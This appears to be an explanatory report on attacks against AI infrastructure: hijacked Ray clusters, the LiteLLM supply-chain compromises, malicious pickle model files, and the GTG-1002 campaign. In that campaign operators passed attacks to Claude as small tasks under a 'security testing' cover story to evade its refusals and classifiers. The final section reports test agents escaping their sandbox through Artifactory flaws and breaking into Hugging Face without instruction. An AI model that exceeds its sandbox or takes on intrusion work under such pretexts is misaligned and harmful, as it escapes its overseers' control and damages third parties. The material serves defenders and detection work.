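| Outgoing connections | Traffic to a mining pool, which combines many miners' work | Encryption on the port that websites use |
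| Scheduled tasks and log-in keys | A download every 15 minutes and a new administrator key | Service names such as "health-monitor" |
| Cloud bill | Charges for extra machines or data transfer | No change if the victim pays for the same machines anyway |

The attackers' script limited its processor use, which would help it avoid triggering a simple alert. It multiplied the number of processors by 0.6 and rounded down, so on a cluster with 64 processors it would claim 38. If the company's own jobs used another 15% of the cluster, the total would be about 74%, below an alert level of 80%. A better rule would compare the load with the jobs that staff had submitted. When nobody is running anything, the load should be close to zero, so a steady 60% all night is easy to see.

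The attackers weren't always this careful. Lumelsky and Elbaz found several clusters with processor use at 99% or 100%, where the simple alert would have worked. The attackers also killed rival miners by stopping any process that used more than 25% of a processor, and sometimes stopped the victims' own work. An engineer might first have noticed a training job that kept failing.

Graphics processors were harder to check from Ray itself. On one cluster, the dashboard showed them at 0% use while a process held 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a miner was running outside the processes that Ray measures. A team that also collects readings directly from the processors could set an alert for this mismatch.

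Outgoing connections are harder to hide, because a miner has to send its results somewhere. Each machine also makes the download every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, which is too regular to be a person. But blocking an address works only briefly. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the attackers had a replacement on GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub removed that one a week later, they opened another within two hours.

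### Why vulnerability scanners missed it

Many vulnerability scanners list the software an organisation has installed and look up each version in a database of known flaws. This failed for Ray in several ways. Many tools ignore disputed entries like Ray's, and in March 2024 Google's open-source vulnerability database didn't include the flaw. Google's database has since added an entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, which rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 but still marks it as disputed. The version number also helped little, because the same version of Ray is safe on a closed network and dangerous on an open one.

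A scanner may not find Ray. Field Effect, a security company, points out that Ray can be missing from a company's software inventory because teams often install it as a Python package inside an AI environment, not as a conventional business application.

A scanner that connects to the port over the network can detect the problem directly. Tenable didn't publish its check, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)*, until 19 April 2024, nearly five months after the flaw became public and several weeks after Oligo's report. Anyscale also released a free tool that tests whether an outside server can reach a cluster's ports. The tool can miss a port that the company's network forwards under a different number, and it can't confirm that the program behind an open port is Ray.

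Even a perfect check would show only that attackers could get in. The owner would have to examine the records in the table to learn whether any had done so.

### Why a monitor of model quality would miss it

A miner doesn't change the data a model receives or the answers it gives. If a bank's fraud model ran on a hijacked cluster, its accuracy and the distributions that a drift monitor compares would stay the same.

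The miner might slow the model's responses, depending on how busy the cluster was. A miner that took 60% of the processors would fit alongside a model that needed 30%, but it would compete with a model that needed 70%, and customers would wait longer. An engineer who saw only the slow responses might well add more machines, which would also give the miner more to use.

Attackers with this much access could have altered a model, which might have changed its outputs. Oligo warns of this possibility but doesn't report a case.

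### Stolen access to hosted models

Attackers can use stolen API keys, such as the OpenAI tokens on the compromised clusters, to run hosted models at the victims' expense. Security researchers call this crime LLMjacking. The term also covers unauthorized use of a company's own model server if it is open to the internet.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports on a honeypot that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The requests show how quickly an open model server could attract attention, but they were attempts against a single decoy, so they don't measure how many companies lost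 money.

One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack agent. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, finding new targets, stealing credentials and installing miners. The owner of a hijacked model would pay for this, and would also be the one banned if the provider closed the account for abuse.

A provider's usage log can reveal such theft if it breaks down requests by key, time and model. Suppose a company's chatbot normally costs $200 a day, and a thief uses its key to run an agent for 100,000 steps. If each step sends 20,000 tokens at $3 per million, the run costs

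100,000 × 20,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $6,000

An alert set at $400 a day would go off after about 3,300 steps on a normal day. A company that checked only its monthly invoice would pay for the whole run. Sysdig estimated the cost of one stolen cloud account at $46,000 a day, which would come to about $1.4 million over a 30-day billing period.

A thief with keys from 100 companies could split the same run among them at $60 each, which is within many companies' normal variation in spending. Separate keys for each application make smaller thefts easier to find. If the chatbot's key serves only customers in one country during the day, requests at night for a model the chatbot never uses are suspicious even if they cost little. A self-hosted model has no token bill, so its owner must rely on the server's request log and processor use.

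### Extending server monitoring to AI machines

Most of the signs in these cases also appear in attacks on other servers. Security teams already look for mining software, unexpected scheduled tasks and connections to mining pools. In 2026, the network company Lumen used such signs to investigate a mining campaign against AI services and other software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, contact with a Russian mining service was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common. Lumen could see this contact in network traffic without knowing anything about the models on the servers.

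The owners of Ray clusters could have applied the same checks if they had monitored those machines. Training nodes usually need to contact only a few outside services, such as data storage and software repositories, so an alert for any other destination should produce few false alarms. If GitHub is on the list of allowed services, as it may well be, the rule would miss the attackers' downloads but could still catch the traffic to the mining pool. Antivirus software is less dependable, as 28 of 65 products on the scanning service VirusTotal recognised a miner from the second campaign.

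Nobody has published a test of these checks on the hijacked clusters, and Oligo, which recommends continuous monitoring, sells a product for it. Still, a miner earns money only while it runs, so a security team has weeks or months to find it. Data theft can be much faster, since an attacker can read a password file in a single job, or copy 240 gigabytes in 32 minutes at one gigabit per second. Teams therefore need to keep job histories and connection logs where an attacker can't delete them, so that an investigator who finds a miner can check what else the intruder took.

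Monitoring also has to include developers' computers. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes another flaw in Ray, which let a malicious web page run commands on the laptop of a developer who opened it. Anyscale fixed the flaw in November 2025, but in August 2026 CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using. A scan of a company's internet addresses wouldn't find such a laptop, because its copy of Ray need not be open to the internet.

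## Malicious code in AI components: the LiteLLM compromise

The attackers in the Ray cases had to find machines that were open to the internet. Attackers can also plant harmful code in a component that AI teams then install themselves. On 24 March 2026, attackers did this to LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. An AI gateway is software that passes an organisation's requests to one or more models and can log or block them. According to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*, LiteLLM converts requests for over 100 language models into one standard format. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025.

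### The route in through a security scanner

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known flaws. After an earlier break-in, Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, replaced its passwords and keys but didn't cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua later said the attackers could have used an old one that still worked to steal the replacements. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from there through JavaScript packages and the tools of another security company, Checkmarx, to LiteLLM, which the attackers reached five days later.

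LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer identify three weaknesses in its release process in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system didn't pin the version of Trivy it used, ran Trivy's scans in the same environment as its other steps, and kept long-lived passwords for publishing releases in that environment. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the passwords during a scan.

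The attackers used them to upload two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. They didn't change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) points out that GitHub had no release matching 1.82.8. A team that compared the two sites could have noticed the missing release, but Python's installer doesn't compare them.

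### What the malicious versions did

Version 1.82.7 ran the harmful code when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also included a file named litellm_init.pth. Python runs commands in such files every time it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. In both versions, it then worked as follows:

1. It collected passwords, cloud credentials, private log-in keys, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, along with environment variables, the settings in which developers often store API keys.
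2. It encrypted them with the attackers' public key, so that only the attackers could read them.
3. It sent them to an internet address that contained LiteLLM's name but belonged to the attackers.
4. It installed a program that regularly checked for further commands.
5. If it had access to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, it tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster.

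Even a company that had recorded all its outgoing traffic couldn't have read what it lost, because the stolen data was encrypted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) therefore tells affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-to-run copy with all its components, was unaffected because it pinned those components to specific versions. The attack affected people and programs that had installed the package from PyPI. The published accounts describe stolen credentials and files, but not stolen prompts.

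### How an engineer noticed

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI research company FutureSearch, reported the compromise after his laptop froze. The table combines times from LiteLLM, PyPI and FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | McMahon's code editor installs 1.82.8 as part of a plug-in |
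| 11:09 | He forces a restart after about 11,000 processes fill the laptop |
| 11:40 | He identifies the malware |
| 11:58 | He downloads a fresh copy from PyPI to confirm it, and reports it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI blocks the package |

A mistake in the malware caused the freeze. The malware started a second copy of Python to run its code, but each new copy also ran the .pth file and started another. Version 1.82.7 didn't include the .pth file, so the attack might have lasted longer if the attackers had stopped at that version.

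McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It first told him that the encoded commands he had seen were not malware, because programming tools often pass code to Python in that form, and suggested that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop. It identified the malware only after he rejected that explanation and asked it to keep looking.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the packages were available for a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, which can't be right because McMahon downloaded one 79 minutes after the first upload. The difference affects which records a team should search. LiteLLM published a user-written script that looks for the two versions in build logs, but its default hours end at 12:44. A team that changed only the date would miss the last 27 minutes in which the packages were available.

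PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads during the attack, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The number of victims is much less certain, because one build system can download a package hundreds of times a day. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The number of pipelines is larger than PyPI's count of downloads, so it probably includes systems that could have installed the package but didn't, or that got it from a copy outside PyPI.

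Most of the evidence was in companies' own logs. Datadog recommends searching network logs for the attackers' addresses, Kubernetes records for new containers with unusual privileges, and cloud logs for Python scripts that read stored passwords. The addresses are strong evidence, but security teams had no reason to suspect them until somebody analysed the malware. Python scripts also read passwords for legitimate reasons, so someone would need to check the results of the last search by hand.

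PyPI now advises developers to set their installers to ignore new releases for a period, for example three days. This delay would have prevented the LiteLLM theft, because PyPI had blocked both versions within three hours. It would also postpone urgent security fixes unless a team makes exceptions for them. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on researchers who examine new packages before anyone uses them. Such researchers found the group's next PyPI target, a telephone package called Telnyx, and their reports triggered an automatic block, but this still took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

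### The second compromise, in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM stopped publishing releases for a week. According to its *v1.83.0*, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with separate environments and short-lived credentials. It also began signing its gateway images so that users could check where they came from.

On 21 October, attackers gained access to LiteLLM again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that in May LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing a key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. The attackers used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

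LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own system built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature shows who published a release, not whether it is safe. PyPI had recommended in April that projects require a person to approve each release, but *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. The attack also reached the public gateway images that had been safe in March.

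The malicious package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists AI providers' keys among the malware's targets. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon cloud log-ins. A company that waited until the next morning to replace its credentials could already have been paying for someone else's requests. However, Martin reports that no organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

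Spending records could reveal such use, but a fault in the gateway can also raise spending. In July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM stopped some customers from reusing text that a model had already processed, and their teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. The models still answered correctly, and no error appeared.

A company can tell the two causes apart by comparing the gateway's log with the provider's usage records. After the July fault, both records would have listed the same requests at a higher price. If a thief uses the provider's key directly, the provider records requests that are missing from the gateway's log.

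### Why gateways and log stores are targets

A gateway is useful for monitoring because every request passes through it. The company can log all its prompts in one place, limit spending and block suspicious text. To do this, the gateway needs the keys to the models and must be able to read what each application sends and receives. Sonatype, a security company quoted by Help Net Security, notes that attackers who compromise such a package can steal these secrets without breaking into the systems behind it.

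Suppose a company runs 20 applications that use five model providers. If each application connects directly, an intruder in one of them may get one or two keys and that application's prompts. An intruder in a shared gateway could get all five keys and read the prompts of all 20 applications.

The log store carries a similar risk, as the earlier contract example showed, and it may also contain keys saved by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a fault in its logging of results from guardrails, the checks that a gateway applies to requests. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could save the user's API key with it in readable form. The key then appeared in spending logs and traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read it.

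A deployer can reduce what an intruder gains in several ways:

- **Removing secrets before storage.** Software can delete keys and passwords from each record before saving it. This code needs testing too. In August, LiteLLM began masking credentials in its records of failed requests, and a fault in the change made those records roughly double in size with every retry. In September, it repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways while their database was unreachable.
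- **Separate keys.** Each application can have its own gateway key, with a spending limit and access only to the models it needs. This limits the damage from a stolen application key, but the providers' keys are still in the gateway.
- **One-way encryption.** The gateway can encrypt prompts with a public key and leave the matching private key on another system. An intruder in the gateway could then read new traffic but not months of old records. The malware used the same method to protect what it stole.
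- **A list of permitted destinations.** A gateway normally needs to contact only the model providers and a few internal systems. Blocking everything else would have stopped the March malware from sending data to its own address.
- **Shorter storage for full text.** A company might delete prompts after 30 days but keep times, accounts, document sources and tool names for a year. It would then have less to lose, but it couldn't search older prompts for an attack like EchoLeak.

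### Model files that run code

LiteLLM is a software package, so its users expected it to contain code. Model files in some formats can also run code when loaded, though many people think of them as collections of numbers. The best-known of these formats is pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, which developers have long used to save models.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction names a function, and another calls it with values from the file. In a normal model file, the function might rebuild a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands and supply a command that downloads malware. Python runs that command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. Pickle models often have names ending in .pth, like the file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, but the two formats are unrelated.

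A scanner can inspect such a file without loading it:

1. It opens the file, which is often a compressed archive, and finds the pickle data inside.
2. It reads the instructions one at a time without carrying them out, and lists the functions they name.
3. It compares these functions with a list of dangerous ones or a list of permitted ones.

A list of dangerous functions is always incomplete, because Python and its add-on packages contain many thousands of functions and some can run commands indirectly. Allowing only functions on an approved list is safer but raises false alarms for legitimate models that use unusual code.

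Studies since 2025 have repeatedly found ways to get past common scanners. Some used functions missing from the scanner's list. Others exploited differences between the scanner and the program that loads the model. For example, a wrong file extension or a damaged archive could make the scanner skip or reject a file that the loading program would still accept. The corrupted files on Hugging Face, described earlier, worked similarly.

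Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file begins with the name, type, size and position of each table of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. Loading it doesn't call functions named in the file. But a model's download page may also offer Python scripts, and some programs will run them if the user agrees. The format also can't prevent an attacker from training a hidden trigger into the numbers.

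Many older models are still available only as pickle files. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default allowed these files to call only a short list of functions. In April 2025, however, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a specially made file run code even with the restriction switched on. A team that has to use a pickle file can first load it on an isolated machine and record any new processes or attempted connections, though this may miss malware that waits before acting.

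In a 2026 survey by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, respondents traced 35% of AI-related breaches to malware in public repositories. The figure covers only breaches that organisations noticed and could trace. Investigators can find a malicious file, but prompt injection may leave no lasting trace, so the survey may overstate the share due to malware. Still, it suggests that the problem extends beyond the researchers' demonstrations.

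### Knowing which components are in use

A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software, with the version and source of each. For an AI system, it should also cover models, training datasets, agents' tools and outside services. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for such lists, have fields for models and datasets. A useful entry for a model includes its file format and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

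On the day of the March attack, a security team could have used the bill of materials to answer only some of the questions it faced.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Which of our systems contain LiteLLM, and in what version? | Bill of materials |
| Did any of them install it during the attack? | Build and installation logs |
| Did the malicious code run? | Process records, leftover files, network connections |
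| Which credentials could it reach? | List of the passwords and permissions on each machine |
| Did we publish anything from an affected machine? | Release records |

Without the first answer, the team would have to search every computer before it could start on the other questions. A team that knows its components can also rule out a problem quickly. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's maintainers could tell users that LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's models without using that package.

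But a list covers only the systems somebody put on it. FutureSearch's own project used LiteLLM 1.70.4, an old and safe version, so an accurate bill of materials for the project would have shown nothing wrong. The malicious version reached McMahon's laptop through a plug-in for his code editor. FutureSearch had mostly retired the plug-in, but the editor still loaded it automatically, and the plug-in accepted the newest version of LiteLLM. After McMahon deleted the malware, he reopened the editor and triggered the package again.

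The list can also be out of date. Datadog advised customers to search for version 1.82.6 as well, even though it was harmless, because a system listed with that version might have updated itself since the last inventory.

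## Misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

People can also misuse a hosted model by opening accounts with its provider and asking it to do harmful work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, unlike in cases where AI agents attacked without being told to.

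### How the group used Claude

The group built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. These copies could run network scanners, password crackers and other standard tools on the group's machines. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study of banned accounts, give details of one intrusion:

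1. Claude found a flaw in the victim's public web server and used it to send commands into the internal cloud network.
2. It collected log-in keys and other credentials there, some of them from the cloud service's store for secrets.
3. It used these credentials to move from one machine to another.
4. It compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and an operator directed the final download.

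Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defences. According to Anthropic's summary, each intrusion campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

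The estimate of 80% to 90% leaves out much of the preparation. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part.

### When Anthropic noticed

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It published its findings on 13 November. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

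Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how many accounts it involved, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. It says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, and that the cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

Published accounts describe several patterns in Claude's usage records. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote thousands per second in its summary and corrected it the next day.) Claude also received far more text than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

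Each pattern also fits honest customers. A busy customer service chatbot sends several requests per second, a law firm that summarises contracts sends much more text than it receives, and most office workers send their requests during office hours. Anthropic used the first two patterns as evidence of automation and the working hours as one clue to the group's origin. It doesn't say that any of them raised the first alert.

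### What outside researchers found missing

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with such a report, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search for them in their own logs. Anthropic's report had none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that defenders had received neither an indicator nor a hint about attribution. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. A company that had no such agreement and that Anthropic hadn't identified as a target had nothing specific to search for.

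Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said the report left unclear which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's results were. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it attributed the attacks and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. It also estimated that the group had compromised only 10% to 17% of its targets, which could mean either that the targets' defences worked or that the group's method had serious limits.

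These gaps make it hard to verify the attribution or the degree of autonomy, but they aren't evidence that the intrusions didn't happen. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse does publish addresses and domains for several other operations.

### Why single requests look harmless

Security staff scan networks, test passwords and write code that exploits flaws to find weaknesses before an attacker does. A classifier can't determine from one such request whether the network's owner has agreed to it. GTG-1002's framework stored the state of each attack and gave Claude only the next task, which made the owner's consent even harder to judge.

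A provider can learn more by combining requests. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack, where a session is one continuous run of work with the model. Suppose also that each of eight kinds of request is three times as common in attacks as in other sessions. If the requests are independent, the odds of an attack are

odds after n requests = odds before × 3ⁿ

After one such request, the probability is about 0.03%, far too low to justify an investigation. After all eight, the odds are 6,561 to 9,999, a probability of about 40%.

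Judging whole sessions instead of single requests also reduces the number of decisions. If the million daily requests in the earlier base-rate example came in sessions of 50, a detector with the same false-positive rate on sessions would raise about 200 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

The assumption of independence is too generous, however, because an honest security tester may well send all eight kinds of request. If one session in 1,000 belongs to such a tester, testers outnumber attackers by ten to one, and the probability of an attack after all eight requests is at most 9%. GTG-1002's cover story was that it was doing this kind of legitimate testing.

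An account's full history can help distinguish a tester from an attacker. A tester normally works for clients who have given permission, whereas GTG-1002 attacked technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Large security firms also have varied clients, so a provider may still have to ask for proof of permission.

### From sessions to accounts

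The September 2026 report includes operations that spread their work across more than one session. The table shows what a provider gains by judging larger units of activity and how people have avoided detection at each level.

| What the provider judges | What it can reveal | How people avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Content that is harmful by itself | GTG-1002 divided attacks into ordinary technical tasks |
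| One session | The purpose of several steps together | A weapons group in Yemen split its work so that no session revealed its full intent |
| One account | Long projects and the full range of targets | A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts |
| Linked accounts | A whole operation on one provider's service | A studio that ran deceptive dating apps used several providers' models |

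Linking accounts relies on the same kinds of evidence as in the distillation campaigns. Stolen API keys make an account's history less reliable as evidence. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. A provider that looked at each account as a whole would have found mostly legitimate requests, so to detect the misuse it would have had to notice that part of the traffic differed from the rest.

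No provider can see all of an operation that uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that some people use different models for different parts of their work. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other providers, which could then search their own records.

### Clio and the cost of privacy

To judge whole accounts, a provider has to process a great deal of text from people who have done nothing wrong. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read millions of conversations. Its output resembles Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of ways to extract private information from Clio's output, describes the main steps:

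1. A language model summarises each conversation, usually as the request the user made, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Clio groups similar summaries into clusters, and each cluster gets a short description.
3. It removes clusters that have too few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or too few users.
4. Another model checks each description for private information and grades it from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for only general details.

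This kind of analysis can reveal uses of the model that nobody thought to write a rule for. But the steps that protect privacy also remove much of what an investigator needs. Suppose an espionage group has 40 conversations with Claude. If those conversations form their own cluster, Clio removes it because it is below the minimum of 50. If they are grouped with 5,000 conversations from honest security testers, they make up 0.8% of a cluster that Clio might describe as "testing network security".

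Lowering the minimum to 20 would keep the group's cluster, but it would also keep a cluster formed by 20 patients with a rare disease. The first step would still remove the names of the group's targets, which might be the best evidence of an attack.

Clio's minimum number of users per cluster can also hide large operations. Anthropic's September report describes a French advertising agency that used one account to produce at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites. A cluster made up only of those conversations would easily pass a minimum of 50 conversations, but Clio would remove it because it would have only one user.

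The minimum size also protects a person only if the other conversations in the cluster come from other people. An attacker who wanted to learn about one user could submit 49 invented conversations similar to that user's to bring the cluster to 50. The minimum number of users makes this harder, because the attacker would need several accounts.

Clio is therefore better suited to discovering types of misuse than to catching the people responsible. To identify an account, investigators have to return to the conversations themselves, which they can do only if the provider has kept them. In its September report, Anthropic argues that safe access to its models for advanced biology requires evidence of who the users are and some data retention.

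### What requests can't show about intent

Even complete records may not show what a user intends. Over two weeks in April 2026, the dating-app studio's Claude accounts ran more than 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The scheme was fraudulent because the studio's advertising promised that every match was a real person, and that promise didn't appear in the conversations.

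Biology presents a similar problem. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for optimising toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could produce harmful compounds. Anthropic's biological classifier largely let the requests through, as designed. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably identify intent in such areas, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

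In several cases, users revealed their intentions. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane", but also had Claude write briefings that described the plan as a way around European trade controls. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who asked ChatGPT to write comments about American electricity prices and to edit work reports about how to keep social media accounts from being detected. Users who keep such documents away from the model are harder to catch, so published cases probably overrepresent careless users.

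Sometimes the decisive information comes from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI connected the accounts in its report to a wider network partly through public posts on X.

### What providers have measured

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

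This increase doesn't measure misuse of Claude as a whole. The 832 accounts were only some of those banned, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They don't report how many harmless accounts the same safeguards flagged, or estimate how many malicious accounts the safeguards missed.

The study is more useful for showing which signals don't work. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so a detector that counted techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. The strongest sign of high risk was using Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The difference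 is modest, and the scores draw on Anthropic's classifiers and Claude's own grading of users' skill.

Anthropic has since begun blocking some requests to its most capable models in real time, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. It sends riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through a verification programme for security professionals. It is also developing signals for agents that carry out many steps without human input, the feature that set GTG-1002 apart.

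Google uses classifiers, protections within the model and account bans against misuse of Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini and on evidence that a model provider normally lacks, from investigations at victims' sites by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In May 2026, Google reported its first case of an attacker with an exploit that it believes AI helped to develop for a previously unknown flaw. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented a large attack.

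### What the victims could see

GTG-1002's victims could have found signs of the intrusions without knowing that Claude was involved, because the scans and log-ins reached their own systems, even though the prompts went to Anthropic. The published steps of the attack suggest that a web server's log could have contained unusual requests, and a cloud audit log could have recorded a program reading secrets it didn't normally use. Log-in records could have shown the same key being used on many machines, and network logs could have shown a large outgoing transfer.

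The security researcher Kevin Beaumont expected existing detection rules to work against the group's open-source tools, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). This is plausible, since most of the tools were standard, but nobody has published a victim's logs. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim had noticed the intrusion before it notified them. The group also tried stolen credentials on victims' logging systems, which is another reason to store a copy of the logs elsewhere.

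Victims may have little time to react. In a separate case in the September report, criminals with one stolen developer token gained full control of a company's cloud account in about three hours. Rules that detect known malware may also stop working sooner. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its programs and to rebuild any that were detected. Rules based on behaviour, such as unusual access to stored secrets, don't depend on recognising a particular program.

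### Open-weight models on private machines

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. If an attacker runs the model on a private machine, the prompts never reach the developer. The attacker controls the only logs and can switch them off, so nobody else can summarise the conversations, link the accounts or ban the user. If the attacker rents the machine, the company that owns it may see processor use and network traffic, but normally not what the attacker asked the model to do.

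Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose Claude when it could build a private system and avoid being seen. She suggested that the group wanted attention, though Anthropic's report contains no direct evidence of this. Convenience or better performance could also explain the choice.

Other groups already use private models. OpenAI says that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could read the requests for code, but it had no record of the software's use once it ran on the internal model.

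Blocking a user can have the same effect. The life-science platform mentioned earlier responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive requests to more permissive models. If such a model runs on the platform's own machines, no provider can see the work. When an attacker plans a break-in with a model run this way, the victim's logs may be the only records available to a defender.

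## Agents that attack other systems: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the public repository of models, without being told to, whereas GTG-1002's operators chose their targets. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were part of an internal test, not a product. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own.

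OpenAI describes the test, ExploitGym, in an August 2026 technical report. Each agent receives a target program with a known flaw and must produce a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages.

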